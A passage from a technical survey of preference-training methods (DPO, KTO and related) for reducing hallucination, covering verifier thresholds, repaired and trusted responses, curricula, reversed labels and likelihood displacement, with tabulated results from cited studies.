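Their model reads three-dimensional brain scans and writes a report that rates the condition of several brain regions, compares the scan with an earlier one and gives a diagnosis. The report has fixed fields, so a program can check it. The verifier compares the ratings with volumes measured by FreeSurfer, a standard program for analysing brain scans. The model does not receive these measurements for the current scan. Ratings near the boundary between two severity levels can earn partial credit, because a tiny difference in volume could change the correct label.

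The model writes four reports for each scan. The best becomes the chosen response and the worst becomes the rejected one. If the best report scores below a quality threshold, the correct report replaces it as the chosen response. This is meant to let the model keep learning from the scans it handles worst.

Adding the DPO stage reduced the share of normal regions that the model wrongly rated as severely affected from 4.1% to 2.2%. Accuracy on individual regions rose from 81.6% to 82.6%. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 93.3% to 93.7%, or about two more of the 479 test scans. Jiang and colleagues do not give a value for the quality threshold. They also did not train a version without substitution, so it is unclear how much the trusted reports contributed to these gains.

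*IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted answers for a different purpose and has no external verifier. A vision-language model writes five responses to each prompt, and each response gets a score based on how much more likely the response has become since the previous version of the model. The score falls if that increase is larger when the image is hidden, since the response then probably reflects language habits more than the picture. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair.

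A reference answer replaces the chosen response when a length filter flags a pair whose prompt asks for a description, or when the order of the pair clearly conflicts with the reference answer. A low score alone does not trigger a replacement, so the method mainly guards against length bias and reversed pairs. Li and colleagues did not test the effect of these replacements separately.

### Rewriting the chosen response

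Many prompts have no trusted answer, but a model can try to fix the response that is already there. Alqahtani and colleagues tested this on the 8,386 pairs released by the HSA-DPO team. In these pairs, the rejected response contains a hallucination and the chosen response is a rewritten version meant to remove it. The rewrite may keep the error, introduce another or lose something true, so the researchers added three steps:

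1. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini each look at the image and judge whether the chosen response is clearly better supported, keeps the essential correct content and adds no important new error. The pair passes if either judge approves.
2. If both judges reject the pair, LLaVA-1.5-7B revises the chosen response, using the image, the recorded errors and the judges' reasons. The rejected response stays the same.
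3. GPT-4.1-mini applies the same test to the revised pair. The pair returns to the training data if it passes and is dropped if it fails.

In one setting, the judges received only these criteria. In the other, they also saw two written examples, one of a pair to approve and one of a pair to reject.

| | Without examples | With two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 8,386 | 8,386 |
| Accepted at the first check | 7,818 | 7,132 |
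| Rejected at the first check | 568 | 1,254 |
| Revised | 473 | 1,063 |
| Revisions approved | 244 | 746 |
| Pairs ready for training | 8,062 | 7,874 |

The examples made the first check much stricter. A larger share of the revisions then passed the second check (70% compared with 52%), so this setting produced three times as many approved repairs. Four approved pairs were lost during final data preparation. Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each set, adding a small margin based on the error's severity.

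| Training | Descriptions with an invented object, Object HalBench | Descriptions with a hallucination, AMBER | Content coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.00% | 35.9% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary DPO on the original pairs | 37.67% | 25.2% | 49.9% |
| Checked and repaired, without examples | 36.00% | 25.5% | 49.6% |
| Checked and repaired, with two examples | 40.33% | 26.9% | 50.4% |

The model trained on more repairs hallucinated more on both benchmarks. The study cannot establish why, because the examples affected both checks, but the counts offer a partial explanation. The stricter setting made more repairs but ended with 188 fewer pairs. Most of its extra repairs probably replaced chosen responses that the judges would have accepted without the examples. The replacements came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which invents an object in about half of its own descriptions, and only one judge checked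 them.

Chance may also have contributed to these differences. On Object HalBench's 300 images, the better of the two repaired sets beat ordinary DPO by five descriptions, and the other lost to it by eight. Each result comes from a single training run.

Content coverage fell in every trained model. It fell by 2.1 points with the repaired set without examples, but also by 1.8 points with ordinary DPO, so repair explains little of the loss. On POPE, after training on the same repaired set, the model's yes answers were correct slightly more often, but it recognised fewer of the objects present (78.33%, down from 79.13%). Both results suggest that the model had become more cautious.

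The repaired runs differ from ordinary DPO in the judging, the repairs, the margin and the number of pairs, so their effects cannot be separated. The margin is too small to explain much, as the previous section showed. In the setting without examples, 97% of the training pairs were original ones that passed the first check, so the data barely changed. A run that dropped the failed pairs without repairing them would show what repair adds, and Alqahtani and colleagues list this as future work. They also did not have people check the judges' decisions.

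### Why a correct answer may teach little

A trusted answer or a rewrite may use wording that the model would hardly ever produce. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that a model learns little from such off-policy responses in DPO, even when they are correct.

In the formula behind DPO, the ideal model's probability for each response is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 improves a response's odds by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That is usually enough to make the trusted answer more likely than the false one. But if the reference model makes its own false answer a trillion times more likely than the trusted one, the false answer is still about 45 million times more likely under the ideal model.

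Another obstacle is that the updates can become too small before the trusted answer becomes likely. Suppose the trusted answer has a log-probability of −200 under the reference model, while the model's usual answers are near −50. Training raises the trusted answer's log-probability to −150 and leaves the rejected answer's unchanged. The preference gap Δ is now 50, so the update factor has fallen from 0.05 to 0.0007. The pair now has almost no effect on training, although the trusted answer is still far less likely than the model's usual ones.

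Yang and colleagues checked this on 200 responses that GPT-4V had heavily revised. DPO alone hardly changed the trained model's average log-probability for the words in those responses.

Yu and colleagues made a similar argument and tested it more directly. In the second round of their training, described earlier, the chosen responses were the model's samples that had passed a hallucination classifier. In a comparison run, they replaced each chosen response with the dataset's reference answer and kept the rejected responses the same. Neither run used the tie-based weights.

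| Chosen responses in the second round | Descriptions with an invented object, Object HalBench | Hallucination rate, MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 48.67% | 0.50 |
| The model's own samples | 13.67% | 0.34 |
| Reference answers | 24.33% | 0.48 |

Training on the reference answers reduced hallucination, but training on the model's own samples reduced it much more. The order of training may partly explain the difference, since the first round had already used reference answers as the chosen responses and a second round of them had less to add. Yu and colleagues also observed that training on reference answers made responses longer, which gives more opportunities for errors. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because 7.20% of the objects mentioned were invented after training on reference answers, compared with 3.45% after training on the model's own samples.

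Li and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on reference answers and then ran two rounds of preference training. When the preference pairs came mostly from the model itself, 8.6% of the trained model's Object HalBench descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 17.3% when the pairs came from a fixed set corrected by people. This comparison is less controlled than the one by Yu and colleagues, because the rejected responses differed as well as the chosen ones.

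The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, called OPA-DPO, is to make the corrected answers more likely before DPO begins:

1. The model writes a response to each of 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V compares the response with the image and a reference answer, then corrects the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model both the corrected responses and the reference answers.
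4. The fine-tuned model becomes the starting point and the reference model for DPO, with its original responses as the rejected ones.

Small edits help because most of the corrected response is still in the model's own words. The DPO stage also includes terms that encourage the model to use the image and penalize drops in the chosen response's probability. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show what each stage contributed.

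| Training | Descriptions with a hallucination, AMBER | Descriptions with an invented object, Object HalBench | Content coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.67% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 28.00% | 52.8% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 23.00% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.00% | 47.9% |

DPO alone more than halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, so off-policy corrections can teach a model a good deal. Yang and colleagues' claim that strictly off-policy answers can "never" be learned is too strong if it is taken to cover corrections like these. DPO can also reduce hallucination by making the rejected response less likely, even if the chosen one does not become more likely.

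The combination was clearly best, but this does not prove that fine-tuning made DPO more effective, because the model also received extra training on good answers. If each stage had reduced hallucination by the same proportion as it did alone, the combined rates would have been about 15.1% on AMBER and 11.6% on Object HalBench. The actual rate was lower on AMBER and slightly higher on Object HalBench. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it was lower than expected on both. Fine-tuning first therefore seems to help DPO, but much of the gain would be expected even if the two stages worked independently.

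Fine-tuning on the corrected answers also slightly raised content coverage. DPO then lowered it by about five points, so the loss must come from the preference stage rather than from the corrected answers themselves.

These findings matter most when a bad example is replaced rather than corrected. LoV3D replaces the model's best attempt with a trusted report only when that attempt is poor, which is when the report is likely to differ most from anything the model would write. Both LoV3D and IRIS fine-tune the model before DPO, which should reduce this gap. Without this fine-tuning, the model may learn more from a small correction to its best sample than from a perfect answer in unfamiliar words.

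Fine-tuning on trusted answers could be riskier for factual text than for image descriptions. A vision-language model can find the evidence for a corrected description in the picture, but a text model without search must rely on memory. Fine-tuning it on accurate but unfamiliar answers before DPO might strengthen the tendency, seen in the FLAME pilot study, to assert things the model does not know.

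## Should strictness and weights change during training?

A threshold or weight that suits an untrained model may not suit the same model halfway through training, when it makes fewer mistakes and has already learned the clearest pairs. Developers can change four things as training goes on:

- **The threshold**, which is the verifier score that a response has to reach.
- **The order of the pairs**, for example easy ones first and hard ones later.
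- **The weight of a term in the loss**, such as how much a verified answer counts relative to the model's own samples.
- **The data**, if the developer draws new responses from the partly trained model in each round and scores them again.

Most published methods change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

### A fixed threshold against a fixed share

New data change how strict a filter is, even if the developer keeps every setting the same. Suppose a developer samples responses to the same ten prompts in three rounds, and the model improves between rounds.

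| Round | Scores of the ten chosen responses | Kept at a fixed threshold of 0.8 | Lowest score kept if the top 30% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92, 0.86, 0.80, 0.71, 0.65, 0.58, 0.50, 0.42, 0.33, 0.20 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.57, 0.45, 0.30 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.89, 0.86, 0.83, 0.81, 0.62, 0.40 | 8 | 0.94 |

Both rules keep the same three responses in round 1. By round 3, the fixed threshold keeps eight, while the fixed share still keeps three and drops five that would have passed in round 1. The fixed threshold therefore becomes more lenient relative to the model, and its extra pairs come partly from prompts that the model now handles well. The fixed share becomes stricter in absolute terms and needs a verifier that can distinguish a 0.94 response from a 0.92 one, but many verifiers give nearly all good responses the same score.

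Under the mixed-prompt rule, which needs at least one passing and one failing sample per prompt, a model that gets good enough will run out of training pairs unless the developer raises the threshold or finds harder prompts. If each of four samples passes independently with probability p, the share of prompts that qualify is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. This is 75% at p = 0.3, 88% at p = 0.5, 59% at p = 0.8 and 19% at p = 0.95.

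### Drawing new samples each round

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) trained models over three rounds. In each round, they wrote new prompts, sampled responses from the current model, scored them against Wikipedia and added them to the training data. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each response instead of a preference pair. A response counts as good if its F1@100 is above a threshold. F1@100 combines precision and recall as VeriScore does, with K fixed at 100 claims.

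Huang and Chen's original account of FactAlign gives a fixed threshold of 0.75, while Amatya and colleagues describe the threshold as set at the model's own mean. The two thresholds could be nearly equal in a single round, since 0.75 split the labels about evenly, but they would diverge as the model improved. On the test prompts, Gemma-2B averaged 0.617 before this training, 0.771 after one round and 0.865 after three. If the training prompts gave similar scores, a threshold at the mean would have risen by about 0.15 between the first round and the second, while the fixed threshold would have gone from above the model's average to below it. Under the original account, the filter therefore becomes easier to pass as the model improves.

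The only test of the threshold kept it constant within each run. After one round, F1@100 was 74.3% with a threshold of 0.65, 77.1% with 0.75 and 73.7% with 0.85. Huang and Chen suggest that the middle value worked best because it balanced the good and bad labels. If so, that is a reason to adjust the threshold as the model changes, but it applies more to KTO than to DPO, where every pair has one good and one bad response.

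Three rounds gave a much higher score than one (86.5% against 77.1%), but each round also added prompts, samples and updates. Repeating the same data for several passes made results worse, which suggests that the new samples mattered and not just the extra updates. Most of the gain came from making more claims per answer, since the share of supported claims rose only from 78.4% after one round to 79.6% after three. Before this training, the model made about 67 claims per answer, of which about 15 were unsupported. After three rounds, it made about 135, of which about 28 were unsupported.

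*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) offers a fairer test of fresh samples, in mathematics and programming. Its method fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions and uses DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to train a separate verifier, which later picks the best of many attempts. Three rounds of 16 samples per problem gave better results than a single round of 48, so newer samples can help even when the total number stays the same. A fourth round on programming problems added only 0.3 points.

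Hosseini and colleagues also tried putting the verifier inside V-STaR's training loop, though only for programming. Normally, V-STaR keeps every solution that reaches the known answer or passes the test cases. In the variant, the model wrote 64 programs for each problem, and the next round trained on at most eight correct programs that the verifier ranked highest. After three rounds, 46.3% of single attempts were correct, or 53.2% when the verifier picked the best of 64. They saw no substantial gain over leaving the verifier out of the loop, even though the variant drew four times as many samples per round.

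The result provides little evidence about filtering for hallucination, because the test cases had already removed the wrong programs and the verifier could only choose among correct ones. Factual text usually has no such check, so the verifier has to separate true responses from false ones by itself.

### Showing the model easy pairs first

Curriculum learning means training on easy examples before hard ones. For preference pairs, the usual measure of difficulty is the gap between the two responses' scores, as in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), where a narrow gap means a hard pair. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applies curriculum learning to image generators and argues that starting with clear-cut pairs keeps the model from overfitting to noise in the data or to the reward model's biases.

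That argument depends on a wide gap meaning a reliable label. In Lin's data, the pairs with the widest gaps had less reliable labels than average, so a curriculum sorted by gap would have started with those pairs.

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) used a verifier to order the training data. They trained a detector, which decides whether an answer is hallucinated, rather than a model that writes answers. The verifier, MiniCheck, scored how well the context appeared to support each false answer. Low-scoring answers are easy to recognise as false, so training started with those and moved on to more plausible ones. The team also tried four score ranges, and the table gives the detectors' F1 averaged over two test sets.

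| MiniCheck scores of the false answers used | 1-billion-parameter detector | 3-billion-parameter detector |
|---|---|---|
| All (0 to 1) | 0.614 | 0.743 |
| Easiest removed (0.25 to 1) | 0.637 | 0.756 |
| Hardest removed (0 to 0.75) | 0.499 | 0.714 |
| Both removed (0.25 to 0.75) | 0.625 | 0.712 |

Removing the easiest answers improved results slightly, while removing the most plausible ones worsened them by a larger amount. Each run used a fixed range, so the table shows which examples are useful but not whether a cut-off should change during training.

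A second experiment compared the sorted training with a random version. On medical questions, the larger detector's F1 was 0.759 with sorting and 0.694 without it. On general questions, it was 0.753 with sorting and 0.631 without it. Pandit and colleagues describe the random version as random selection of false answers, so the two runs may have used different examples as well as a different order. The smaller detector's gains are weaker evidence for sorting. Its accuracy on the medical questions was only 52.7%, and its precision and F1 imply that it flagged about 95% of the hallucinated answers, which a detector can do by flagging almost every answer.

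The method also relies on knowing which answers are false. The false answers in this dataset were written to be false, so one with a high MiniCheck score is a difficult example. If the verifier supplies the labels, a rejected response with a high score may instead be correct.

A better test of order comes from general chat data, though it did not use a factuality verifier. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sorts pairs by how clearly a judge's scores separate the responses and how much the model's answers to the prompt vary. It compares easy-to-hard stages with the same stages filled at random. Over five random seeds, the random version scored 8.08, ordinary DPO scored 8.15, and the easy-to-hard version scored 0.20 more than the random one and about 0.13 more than ordinary DPO. Order therefore made a difference, but about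 a third of the gain over the random version only made up for the loss from splitting training into stages.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) also isolates the effect of training order, in a reinforcement learning method that adapts a model to users with different preferences. To adapt to a hard-to-satisfy user, the method first trains on a sequence of other users' preferences. Shuffling that sequence, with the same number of stages and the same budget for each, gave worse results throughout. Because each stage has a different goal, this setup is less similar to filtering than reordering pairs within one dataset is.

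Some methods target different kinds of error at different stages. Xu (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, first fine-tunes a model on basic tasks such as recognising objects and reading text in images, then uses DPO on a smaller set of harder cases, including ambiguous spatial relations and questions with false premises. The rejected responses in the DPO stage are correct answers with small alterations, so they stay plausible. This stage changes the training method and the data as well as the kind of error, so comparing the model before and after it cannot show whether the order matters. Testing the effect of order would require a run on the same examples, with the same two training methods, but with the kinds of error mixed together.

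### Changing the weights

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives verified answers a large weight early in training and reduces it later. Its method, GraphDPO, covers mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to each problem, usually eight, and an automatic check ranks them. The loss compares each answer with all the worse ones at once, and with only two answers it is the same as DPO. The group also includes a verified solution as an extra top-ranked answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the weight of this solution falls linearly from 2.5 to 1, while each of the model's own answers keeps a weight of 1.

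The reasoning is that a weak model gets few problems right at first, so it has few good answers of its own to learn from. The results fit this. With two samples per problem, adding the verified solution raised accuracy from 88.8% to 91.8%. With eight samples, it raised accuracy only from 92.4% to 92.8%, a gain about as large as the variation between random seeds.

Those comparisons show that having a verified solution helps, but they don't show whether reducing its weight does. The team tried several starting weights, always with the same kind of decline, and found little difference between 2.0 and 2.5. They report no run with a constant weight.

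That run would matter because the verified solution's influence falls even at a constant weight, and the schedule makes the fall steeper. In the code printed in the paper, the loss for a problem is a weighted average over the verified solution and the model's correct answers. If two of the eight answers are correct early in training, a weight of 2.5 gives the verified solution 2.5/4.5 = 56% of the total, and a weight of 1 gives it 33%. Once seven are correct and the scheduled weight has fallen to 1, its share is 12.5% with either the schedule or a constant weight of 1.

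Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SciGen-Verifier*, go from a lenient reward to a strict one. They use reinforcement learning to train a verifier for scientific diagrams. In the first stage, the reward is

R = α × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) + β × (share of listed checkpoints that the reasoning covers)

While the verifier's accuracy is low, β is relatively high, so the verifier earns credit for examining the right features even if its verdict is wrong. As accuracy improves, α becomes the larger weight. A second stage also rewards a correct explanation and correct instructions for fixing the diagram. The researchers argue that giving this full reward too early would make training unstable, because an explanation can be right only if the verdict is right.

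Accuracy was 80.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 83.6% with only the first stage added, 82.7% with only the second, and 86.3% with both. The stages added 3.5 and 2.6 points separately and 6.2 points together, so there is little sign that the first made the second more effective. Removing a stage also changes the amount of training, and the comparison does not test moving weights against fixed ones or the two stages in reverse order.

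### Lenient first or strict first?

A weak model rarely passes a strict test, which is a reason to start leniently. In the invented example at the start of this section, a threshold of 0.9 would keep one response in round 1 and four in round 3. The first few responses to pass will tend to come from easy prompts, so a strict start narrows the range of prompts the model trains on. An imperfect response can also be useful early on, as long as it is better than what the model usually writes. Later, the same response may be worse than the model's average, and training on it could hold the model back. The threshold should therefore rise as the model improves, as it does when a fixed share of responses is kept.

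The argument for starting with a strict threshold is that a verifier's acceptances are less reliable when the model is weak. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of sound responses and 40% of faulty ones. If 40% of the model's responses are sound, the verifier accepts 36 sound and 24 faulty ones out of every 100, so 60% of the accepted responses are sound. Once 80% of the model's responses are sound, it accepts 72 sound and 8 faulty ones, so 90% of the accepted responses are sound. Because acceptances at the same threshold become more reliable as the model improves, developers can later relax the threshold and add harder prompts.

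This second argument holds only if the verifier's error rates stay the same, and training can change them. The model in VERI-DPO improved far more according to the verifier that selected its pairs than according to GPT-4o. If the verifier misses a growing share of the remaining errors, relaxing the threshold is riskier than calculated. Raising it may not help either, because a response with errors the verifier can't detect can still get a very high score.

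Developers often reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, as training proceeds, so the order of the data affects how much each pair counts. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the first half of training accounts for 75% of the learning rate summed over all steps. Pairs that appear only in the first half then have about three times the influence of pairs that appear only in the second, assuming similar gradients. An easy-to-hard order therefore also down-weights hard pairs, and starting with a strict filter also down-weights doubtful ones. DPO partly offsets this for pairs with reversed labels that arrive late, because its update factor for them grows once the model has learned the right answer.

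If harder pairs are those with a narrower gap between responses, a curriculum that goes from easy to hard lowers the minimum gap during training. The small gain in the chat experiment is therefore weak evidence for starting with a strict minimum gap and relaxing it later, though curriculum results are easy to misread as support for raising the threshold. The experiment does not show when to accept a lower score for the chosen response.

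Whether to add doubtful pairs later in training probably depends on why they scored low. If their chosen responses are mostly false, adding them later only delays the harm. If the responses are mostly correct answers to hard questions, a model that has learned the basics may benefit from them. A developer can find out by checking a sample by hand, which is cheaper than testing several schedules.

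A brief search found no experiment that measured hallucination and varied only the schedule. Such an experiment would train on one fixed set of pairs, with the same number of updates and the same total weight for each pair. It would compare a rising threshold, a falling one and a random order, and correct for the learning rate. It would need several random seeds and a judge that had no part in selecting the pairs.

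Without that evidence, a constant setting is the sensible default for a single round of training. Lin's gains barely changed between thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90, so changing the threshold within that range during training would probably have achieved little there. With several rounds of new samples, a fixed score threshold may keep a different share of responses each round, so the developer has to choose whether to hold the score or the share constant. The developer can see how far the filter has drifted by recording the share kept in every round and checking the precision of some accepted responses by hand.

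## Why do filtering and reweighting affect training stability?

Preference training can go wrong even while its loss falls smoothly. Runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models of different quality. Chosen responses can become less likely, although training is meant to favour them. A model can improve on its training prompts and get worse on new ones. All three problems count as instability here. Filtering and reweighting affect these problems because they determine how much the updates from different pairs agree.

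### Why a reversed pair pulls harder as the model improves

The DPO update for one pair is

update = βσ(−βΔ) × h

h = ∇log π(c|x) − ∇log π(r|x)

where ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that raises a log-probability fastest. Swapping the two labels turns h into −h and Δ into −Δ. When training starts, Δ is zero and the factor is β/2 either way, so a reversed pair gives exactly the opposite update to the correctly labelled pair.

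Once the model favours the true response, a reversed pair produces a larger update than a correct one. Let Δ now be the gap in favour of the true response. The correct pair's factor is βσ(−βΔ) and the reversed pair's is βσ(βΔ). Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the reversed pair's update is e^(βΔ) times as large. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 20, the ratio is e², or about 7.4.

Most of that ratio comes from the fall in the correct pair's factor, from 0.05 to 0.012. The reversed pair's factor has risen only from 0.05 to 0.088. A few reversed pairs can therefore halt progress. If a share ρ of otherwise identical pairs is reversed, the two sides balance when e^(βΔ) = (1 − ρ)/ρ. With 12% reversed, that happens at Δ ≈ 20, and with 5% at Δ ≈ 29. Real pairs differ, so a model can also get past this point by memorising the false answers as exceptions.

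### How much of the update survives

The factor 1 − 2ρ, used earlier to compare dropping with down-weighting, follows from the same cancellation. If every correctly labelled pair would give the update g, the average update is

(1 − ρ)g + ρ(−g) = (1 − 2ρ)g

When 10% of pairs are reversed (ρ = 0.1), the model gets 80% of the correct update. At ρ = 0.4 it gets 20%, and at ρ = 0.5 it gets nothing. This result assumes that every pair has one right and one wrong response, that all pairs share one gradient, and that reversals are independent of one another. It also assumes that correct and reversed updates are equally large, which is true only at the start of training.

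Anyone who takes ρ from published reversal rates can easily violate that last assumption. Lin counted reversed pairs as a share of all usable pairs, including those with two right or two wrong responses. In the set of 230 pairs examined earlier, the rate was 12%, which would give 1 − 2ρ = 0.76. But only about 94 pairs had a correct chosen response, and about 28 were reversed. Even if all 94 had a wrong rejected response, only 122 pairs would contrast right with wrong, and the 28 reversed pairs would be 23% of them. The factor 1 − 2ρ is therefore at most about 0.54.

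By the same count, filtering at a threshold of 0.9 left about 77 pairs with a correct chosen response and 6 reversed pairs. The net training signal towards the truth was therefore about the same before filtering (94 − 28 = 66) and after it (77 − 6 = 71), but far fewer pairs were training the model towards the wrong response.

This matters for individual training steps, which use small batches. Suppose a batch holds eight pairs that each contrast a correct response with an incorrect one. If 23% of pairs are reversed, about 9% of batches will contain at least four reversed pairs and so give no net push towards correct responses. If 7% are reversed, that happens in about one batch in a thousand. The random seed determines which pairs share a batch and when the bad batches occur.

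### Gains on the training prompts, losses elsewhere

Lin tested six combinations of model and verifier on the MMMU questions that supplied the training pairs and on 200 questions kept out of training. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training pairs | Questions used for training | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, verifier's labels | +3.52 | −1.42 |
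| Pairs that passed the chosen-score filter | +5.87 | +0.98 |
| All pairs, correct labels | +6.67 | +0.80 |

Unfiltered training appeared to work on the training questions, but on unseen questions it improved the model in only two of the six combinations and made it worse in four. Training on filtered data did better than unfiltered training in all six, and better than the untrained model in five.

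The averages are small, since 1.42 points is about three questions out of 200. Lin reports that six wins out of six would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.031), but the six combinations share one test set and three starting models, so they are not independent trials. A repeat on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images, gave the same pattern. Unfiltered training raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the training questions but lowered it by 1.2 points on 300 unseen questions. Filtered training raised accuracy by 7.0 points on the training questions and 2.3 points on the unseen ones.

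Wrong labels are only part of the problem, because training on correct labels also produced very little gain on unseen MMMU questions. Lin separates the two causes by measuring the cosine between updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

- Fidelity (F) compares the update from the verifier's labels with the update that correct labels would give on the same questions.
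- Transferability (T) compares the update from correct labels on the training questions with the update from correct labels on unseen questions.

Together they limit how badly the verifier's update can be aligned with the one that would help on unseen questions:

alignment ≥ FT − √(1 − F²) × √(1 − T²)

If the verifier's update is 40° from the correct one, and the correct one is 39° from the useful one, then the verifier's update is at most 79° from the useful one. The right-hand side is the cosine of that sum. If the sum is less than 90°, a small enough step along the verifier's update must lower the DPO loss on unseen questions with correct labels.

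The table gives Lin's measurements at the start of training. The guaranteed minimum and the product F × T follow from them.

| Model, verifier and questions | Pairs | F | T | Guaranteed minimum | F × T | Measured alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMMU | All | 0.38 | 0.31 | −0.76 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| | Filtered | 0.66 | 0.31 | −0.51 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MathVista | All | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
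| | Filtered | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

On MathVista, the guarantee holds with or without the filter, and unfiltered training improved the score by 8.0 points on 300 unseen questions. On MMMU, the guaranteed minimum is negative, so training could help or hurt.

The product F × T is more informative. It is the expected alignment if the verifier's errors push the model neither towards nor away from what helps on unseen questions. Three of the four measured alignments are close to this product, but for unfiltered MMMU the product is 0.12 and the measured alignment is −0.13. There, the verifier's errors not only diluted the update but also pushed the model away from what would have helped, and the filter removed that push.

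It did so even though the share of reversed pairs fell only from 15.1% to 12.9%. The share of pairs with two wrong responses fell further, from about 50% to 35%, so those pairs may have caused much of the misdirection.

The misdirection also grew during training. Without the filter, alignment fell from −0.13 to −0.22 and fidelity fell from 0.38 to 0.24. With the filter, alignment fell from 0.22 to 0.14 but stayed positive. Reversed pairs whose influence grew over time would have this effect, though Lin did not test whether they were the cause. Computing F and T requires correct answers, so researchers can use them to explain a failure but not to guide training on unlabelled data.

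### Why the chosen response can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −50. If the chosen response drops to −60 and the rejected one to −80, the gap Δ grows to 20 and the loss falls, although the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely. The lost probability has moved to responses outside the pair, which no verifier has checked.

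Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. In their main experiments, the chosen word's probability dropped by 0.21 to 0.96 at its lowest point. Sometimes the drop was harmless because a variant of the same word became more likely. But when they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

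A small example shows how. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, its hidden state. It scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word) by multiplying the hidden state with that token's own list and adding up the products. Suppose the lists have two numbers each: (5, 1) for "No", (6, 0) for "Never" and (−5, 1) for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between their lists, which is (−1, 1). The scores then change in these proportions:

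- "No": −5 + 1 = −4
- "Never": −6 + 0 = −6
- "Yes": 5 + 1 = +6

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. The two negative words have so much in common that their difference points towards the opposite meaning. (Training also changes the tokens' lists, which the example holds fixed.)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES. If H(c) is the sum of the model's hidden states over the chosen response and H(r) is the same sum for the rejected one, then

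CHES = H(c) · H(r) − H(c) · H(c)

Training on groups of 512 pairs from two public preference datasets lowered the probability of the chosen responses more in groups with higher scores, and raised it in groups with low scores. The amount of wording that the two responses in a pair shared did not predict the fall, so corrections that change only a few words do not necessarily cause it.

Another of their experiments resembles training on factual ties, where both responses are equally truthful. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, but for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the rate rose. Ties might have the same harmful effect in factuality training, which would be another reason to drop them, although no one has tested this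 with a factuality verifier.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related mechanism, the squeezing effect. When training pushes down one token's probability, the raw score of every other token rises in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of these gains most. The table shows one large training step that only pushes a token down.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A instead |
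|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.4% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Suppose token B starts a good answer. Training the model to make the unlikely token D less likely nearly halves B's probability, while doing the same to the likely token A raises it. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, DPO's upward push on the chosen token exactly cancels this side effect. After the responses diverge, the upward and downward pushes act on different contexts and no longer cancel.

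Ren and Sutherland trained small models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of response. Nearly all of them, including the chosen ones, became less likely, while the log-probability of the model's top choice of tokens rose from −113 to −63. This squeezing of probability into the top choice will strengthen a hallucination if the model already favors it.

The effect is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely, so rejected responses sampled from the model itself should do less damage than errors inserted by another model. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), squeezing also gets worse late in training because the rejected responses have become unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the effect in particular to easy rejected responses, whose updates can stay large and noisy. Weights that shrink the updates from pairs the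 model has already learned, as in *DA-DPO*, may therefore help with stability as well as difficulty.

The probability of the chosen responses can rise during training, as in Razin and colleagues' low-scoring groups, although some researchers have concluded that it must fall. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises their argument, which equates the average fall in log-probability with a KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two models that is never negative. Log-probability must fall when the model changes if it is averaged over everything the reference model might write, but the chosen responses are only a selected subset of that.

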